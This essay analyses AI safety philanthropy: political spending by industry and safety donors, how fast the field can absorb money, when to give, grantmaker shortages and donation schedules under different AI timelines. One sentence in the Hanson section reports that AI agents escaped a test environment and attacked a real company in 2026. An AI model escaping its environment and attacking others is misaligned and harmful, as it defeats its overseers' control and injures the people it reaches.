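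Funding can explain why an argument gets attention, but it doesn't show whether the argument is correct. Tobacco companies paid for research that played down the harm of smoking, and health charities paid for research that exposed it, so people had to look at the evidence to decide who was right.

#### Distant dangers and present harms

AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as discrimination and surveillance, complain instead that fear of distant catastrophes takes money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Press.lv makes a similar point about fraud, data protection and children's safety.

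Probably little money has moved in this way. Donors who worry about extinction would otherwise probably have given to other causes they rank highly, such as malaria or farm animals, rather than to research on biased algorithms. Leading AI conferences in 2025 also had almost as many ethics papers as safety papers. Some funders now cover both subjects. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, includes AI's effects on young people in the same programme as model safety.

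Attention is harder to share than money, because a parliament has only so many days for AI. But in American politics, advocates for the two concerns have often helped each other. *The Flood*, by the policy writer Leicht, describes a coalition of AI safety groups, child safety campaigners and labour unions that opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws. The ethics researchers' complaint is strongest when a donor or legislator has to choose between the two concerns, and the right choice then depends on how much harm each option would prevent.

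### The money on the other side

Defenders of AI safety funding reply that the industry has far more money. Anthropic's purchase commitments alone total $900 billion, more than 300 times Weiss-Blatt's $2.88 billion. That is a fair answer to the claim that philanthropists dominate AI, but most of that money will pay for computers rather than efforts to persuade voters, so political spending is a better comparison.

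In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, with $100 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future backed more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans in the 2026 elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties by mid-October. Technology workers back one of these groups, Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to another, Public First, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

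The industry could have spent more than it did. Leading the Future still had over $31 million at the end of June, and Curi found that supporters of faster AI development had spent less than their opponents expected. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among employees. Safety donors were therefore a serious force in these elections. Some safety donors, including Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and gave to candidates in both parties, said they had stepped in because they feared that industry money would frighten candidates into silence.

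Employees' donations also complicate the worry about conflicts of interest, because they suggest that people who hold AI shares don't always vote or donate to protect them. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere gave to candidates who favour regulation, sometimes against their employers' preferences.

But more political money may not produce more safety. In 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a draft bill that would have strengthened and funded the American AI testing centre, but also overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it because it would override those laws, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks the bill would probably have failed anyway, but fears that the campaign taught other politicians to avoid the subject. Only a few organisations in Washington are ready to receive donations from newly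 rich AI employees, and most of them follow the same strategy. If that strategy is wrong, a lot of new money will make the mistake larger.

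## If resources arrive late, can they still be used in time?

Safety funding could reach the right total and still come too late to help. Suppose a danger is five years away and justifies $1 billion of safety work a year, but donors give nothing for four years and then $5 billion in the fifth. If the field can spend only $1 billion well in that year, the other $4 billion buys no protection. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend well in a year, given its people and organisations. This capacity tends to grow slowly, because new researchers have to learn the subject and new organisations have to hire staff and earn officials' trust.

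### Early work and late work

Whether an hour of work does more good early or late depends on the task. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that a different approach mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

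Other effects favour starting early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting its course sooner prevents more wasted effort. Training and better management help for longer if they come first. Early work can also attract more workers, and Ord thinks an hour spent on recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research consists of steps that have to be done in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least sure about this effect, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research has to begin.

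Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work to enlarge or redirect the field might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended emphasising recruitment, training and strategy for a decade, then doing more research on particular dangers. Surveys at the time suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Even on his schedule, the decade of preparation ended in 2024.

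Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds that nobody knows when the danger will come. If it comes early, only people working now can help, and there will be few of them. If it comes late, many others will have had time to contribute, so one more person makes less difference. He compares work that would help if human-level AI arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work that would help if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). With logarithmic returns, the comparison is

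value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of soon-work ÷ relevance of later-work) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess each ratio. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, work for the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the colleagues thought that scenario much less likely.

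A second version assumes that work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to a field's efforts today leaves it 1% larger permanently. A late deadline then gives the extra effort more time to multiply. The comparison depends on the chance of each scenario and how much work it has already received. The median guesses give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work for the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work for the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two versions.

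The guesses behind these results varied so much that, in the first version, combining everyone's lowest guesses gives a ratio of 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. The calculation shows that a low probability of early AI isn't enough reason to ignore it, but it can't determine how to divide a budget. Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for early AI because they will probably look foolish. If early AI has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 99% chance that they will seem to have wasted their careers.

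### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that most AI safety work should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to build a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction, when they would have known too little to achieve anything. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he adds that engineers have usually learned to control a technology by studying how it performs particular tasks, and that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. He also worries that if people raise the alarm decades too soon, the public will have learned to ignore such warnings by the time the danger is real.

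Hanson accepts that early work makes sense if AI could leap to great power without warning. If such a leap is 200 years away on average but could happen in any year, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year, which is high enough to justify preparing. But he thinks technology usually advances through many small improvements, so there will be time to react.

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and much of his argument for waiting rested on that estimate. He also wanted to see actual systems before people tried to control them. That is now a reason not to wait, because in 2026 AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked a real company, so researchers have a real example of such a failure.

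#### Can money replace time?

A more lasting disagreement appears in the comments on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Hanson argued that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, so a large effort at the last minute can replace a long one. One reader replied that 50 Einsteins wouldn't have discovered general relativity 50 times as fast. Another guessed that the output of a software project is proportional to the time available multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, a team of 10 that lost half its time would have to grow to 100 to do the same work, and one that lost three quarters of its time would have to grow to 10,000.

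The same reader pointed out an exception. If the solution is a single breakthrough that a small team could make, 100 separate teams have far more chances of finding it than one. Late money would then be quite useful if there were enough good researchers to form the teams. The post's author doubted there would be, because a researcher who waits doesn't cause more researchers to exist later.

AI agents that do research could supply the missing teams, and the newest argument for waiting relies on this possibility. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson suggest that donors who invest in AI now could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100 before a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Donors could then buy AI labour instead of struggling to hire people, so MacAskill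 and Davidson make the case for spending most philanthropic money during this period rather than before it.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply written for Manifund, Carol N (2026) says a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of their money before the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30–50%, pointing out that other future donors already hold AI shares, so their fortunes will grow too. Someone who gives $1 billion today might provide half of the year's funding. If that donor waits and everyone's investments grow tenfold, they will have $10 billion, but that might be only 1% of the trillion dollars given that year.

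That comparison overstates the drop, because the trillion dollars would cover every charitable cause. If a quarter of it went to AI safety, the donor's share would be 4%. But that is still less than a tenth of the original 50%, and under logarithmic returns the donor's impact would fall by about the same proportion.

MacAskill himself worries that giving well may require learning from real-world experience, one step after another, and that no amount of AI labour might speed this up. Ord's skyscraper illustrates the same problem. An AI system could design a thousand inspection schemes in a day, but governments would still need months to try one and see whether companies complied. The money could also arrive after people have lost control of AI, when it can't buy anything useful.

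### The shortage of grantmakers

Current grantmaking gives some evidence of how quickly the field can use money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing preventing it from scaling its impact. This kind of constraint has changed before. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) describes how funders had more money than good projects for years, until this reversed within a month or two.

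Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2026), gives the fullest account of the current shortage in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Muehlhauser, who doubted in 2013 that elites would prepare well for AI, now works at Coefficient Giving. He expects a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Coefficient extended a hiring deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied.

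Much of grantmakers' work goes beyond judging applications. They look for gaps in the field, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, then find someone to found an organisation and help it get started. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up staff for this work.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that he could immediately name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million, including METR and the training programme MATS. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary evaluators distribute millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if they do this well, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if the task is too hard for them, the fund may be doing harm.

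Muehlhauser answered that an organisation that Coefficient likes may still lack money for several reasons. The organisation may want other donors to avoid depending on one, its next project may be less valuable than the alternatives, or Coefficient may have funded it recently and not had time to look again. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

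Alexander is probably right that some money could move at once. But even $10 million for each of his five organisations would total $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. His examples don't show that established groups could absorb billions.

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, questioned whether there was a shortage. He estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has 10 people, each grantmaker has only about three organisations to look after. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the comparison should include people who would work on AI safety if someone funded them. Including them is fair if the aim is to create new organisations, but it makes the shortage very hard to measure, since almost anyone could count as a potential recruit.

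Funders can also give out more money with the same staff by checking proposals less thoroughly. A typical grant at Coefficient now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also gave its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Large grants like this use less staff time per dollar, but a mistake wastes more money.

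### A scenario for the coming money

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models what might happen when donors begin to give away their AI fortunes on a large scale. It estimates how much of this wealth will become cash, how much of the cash donors will give away, and how much of the donations will go to AI safety. It then compares the result with what the field could responsibly use.

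| Year | Funding available | What the field could use |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22bn | $0.22bn |
| 2028 | $6.84bn | $0.92bn |
| 2033 | $6.84bn | At least $6.84bn |
| 2035 | $6.84bn | $14.86bn |

Available funding in 2028 is 31 times the 2025 level, but usable spending is only 4.2 times as high, which leaves nearly $6 billion unspent that year. The surplus adds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and from 2033 the field can use each year's money in full. Its spending capacity grows by an average of 49% a year between 2028 and 2035. If that continued, the field would finish spending the surplus by about 2036.

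Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and its starting point is clearly too low. The model puts 2027 funding at only $0.41 billion because it counts just two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. It leaves out existing funders such as Coefficient Giving, which alone was on track to give over $1 billion in 2026. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, the funders on Manifund's list expect to give about $1.6 billion this year. If they gave the same amount in both 2027 and 2028, total funding would rise fourfold, from about $2 billion in 2027 to $8.4 billion in 2028, compared with 17-fold in the model.

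The estimate of what the field can use also looks low. Coefficient's commitments for 2026 exceed the $0.92 billion that the whole field could use in 2028 under the model. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Chuzeville uses a strict definition of AI safety and Coefficient's grantees will spend some of the money in later years. But if the field can absorb this much from one funder in 2026, it can probably use more than $0.92 billion in 2028.

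A large backlog is still likely if the new money arrives on a scale close to this. If each grantmaker gave away $30 million a year, distributing $6.84 billion a year would take about 230 grantmakers, more than four times Abramovitch's estimate of the present number. Even at $100 million each, it would take about 68. The field would also need enough founders and researchers to receive the grants.

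Donors can shorten the delay by bringing money forward. *we need unhobbled donors* (2026) suggests that Anthropic employees borrow against their future donations. It also proposes swaps, in which one donor supports AI safety now and another later gives to the first donor's preferred cause. Its author works in the field and so has an interest in early funding, but that doesn't weaken the reasons for it. Officials trust an organisation with a record of several years, and a donation that arrives after an election can't affect the result. Coefficient also thinks money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

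### Two, ten or thirty years

Whether late resources can still be used in time depends on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it comes in two years, most of the new money will be too late. In Chuzeville's scenario, the field could use only 13% of the funding available in 2028. Someone who started a doctorate now wouldn't finish in time, and a new organisation would barely be established. Money would be best spent on things existing teams could begin at once, such as testing models, securing them against theft and buying computing power for researchers who already have good experiments to run. AI companies could help fastest by moving their own chips and staff to safety work, which in Gan's model also works best early on.

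If transformative AI is ten years away, late money is much less of a problem. The field could absorb all of Chuzeville's new funding from 2033 and spend most of the backlog before transformative AI arrived. But that requires capacity to grow by about half every year, which won't happen unless someone pays for it. The next few years would be the time to train grantmakers and researchers and to found organisations that could later use much larger sums. Researchers would still have to start early on problems that take many steps to solve.

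If transformative AI is thirty years away, Ord's original advice applies almost unchanged. Much of today's research on particular models could be obsolete by then, while training, strategy and political influence would keep their value. Hanson's case for saving is also strongest when the wait is this long. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 billion becomes $4.3 billion after thirty years, and whoever spends it will know far more about the danger. Some research would still be worth doing now, because it helps show which risks are real and gives new recruits something to learn from.

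Nobody knows which of these is right, so donors have to plan for all three. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) proposes a simple rule of spreading donations evenly over the years that remain, so a donor would give 20% of the original sum each year if five years are left, and 10% if ten are. A donor who is unsure divides the money among the possible dates according to their probability. With a median of seven years, this works out to about 20% in the first year and less later on. In an earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeded 5% a year even if AI came early, so the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, the newer rule ignores investment returns.

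Under the newer rule, someone who thinks two, ten and thirty years equally likely would give about 21% of their money in each of the first two years, 4.4% in each of the next eight, and 1.1% a year after that. The two-year possibility accounts for about four fifths of the giving in the first two years, although its probability is only one in three.

A donor with $100,000 could start following this schedule now. A donor with $10 billion would have to give $2.1 billion a year, which is more than all the main funders together expect to give in 2026. The field probably couldn't use that much more money well at once. Very large donors may therefore have to give more slowly than the schedule suggests, and spend more of their early money on the people and organisations that would let them give faster later.
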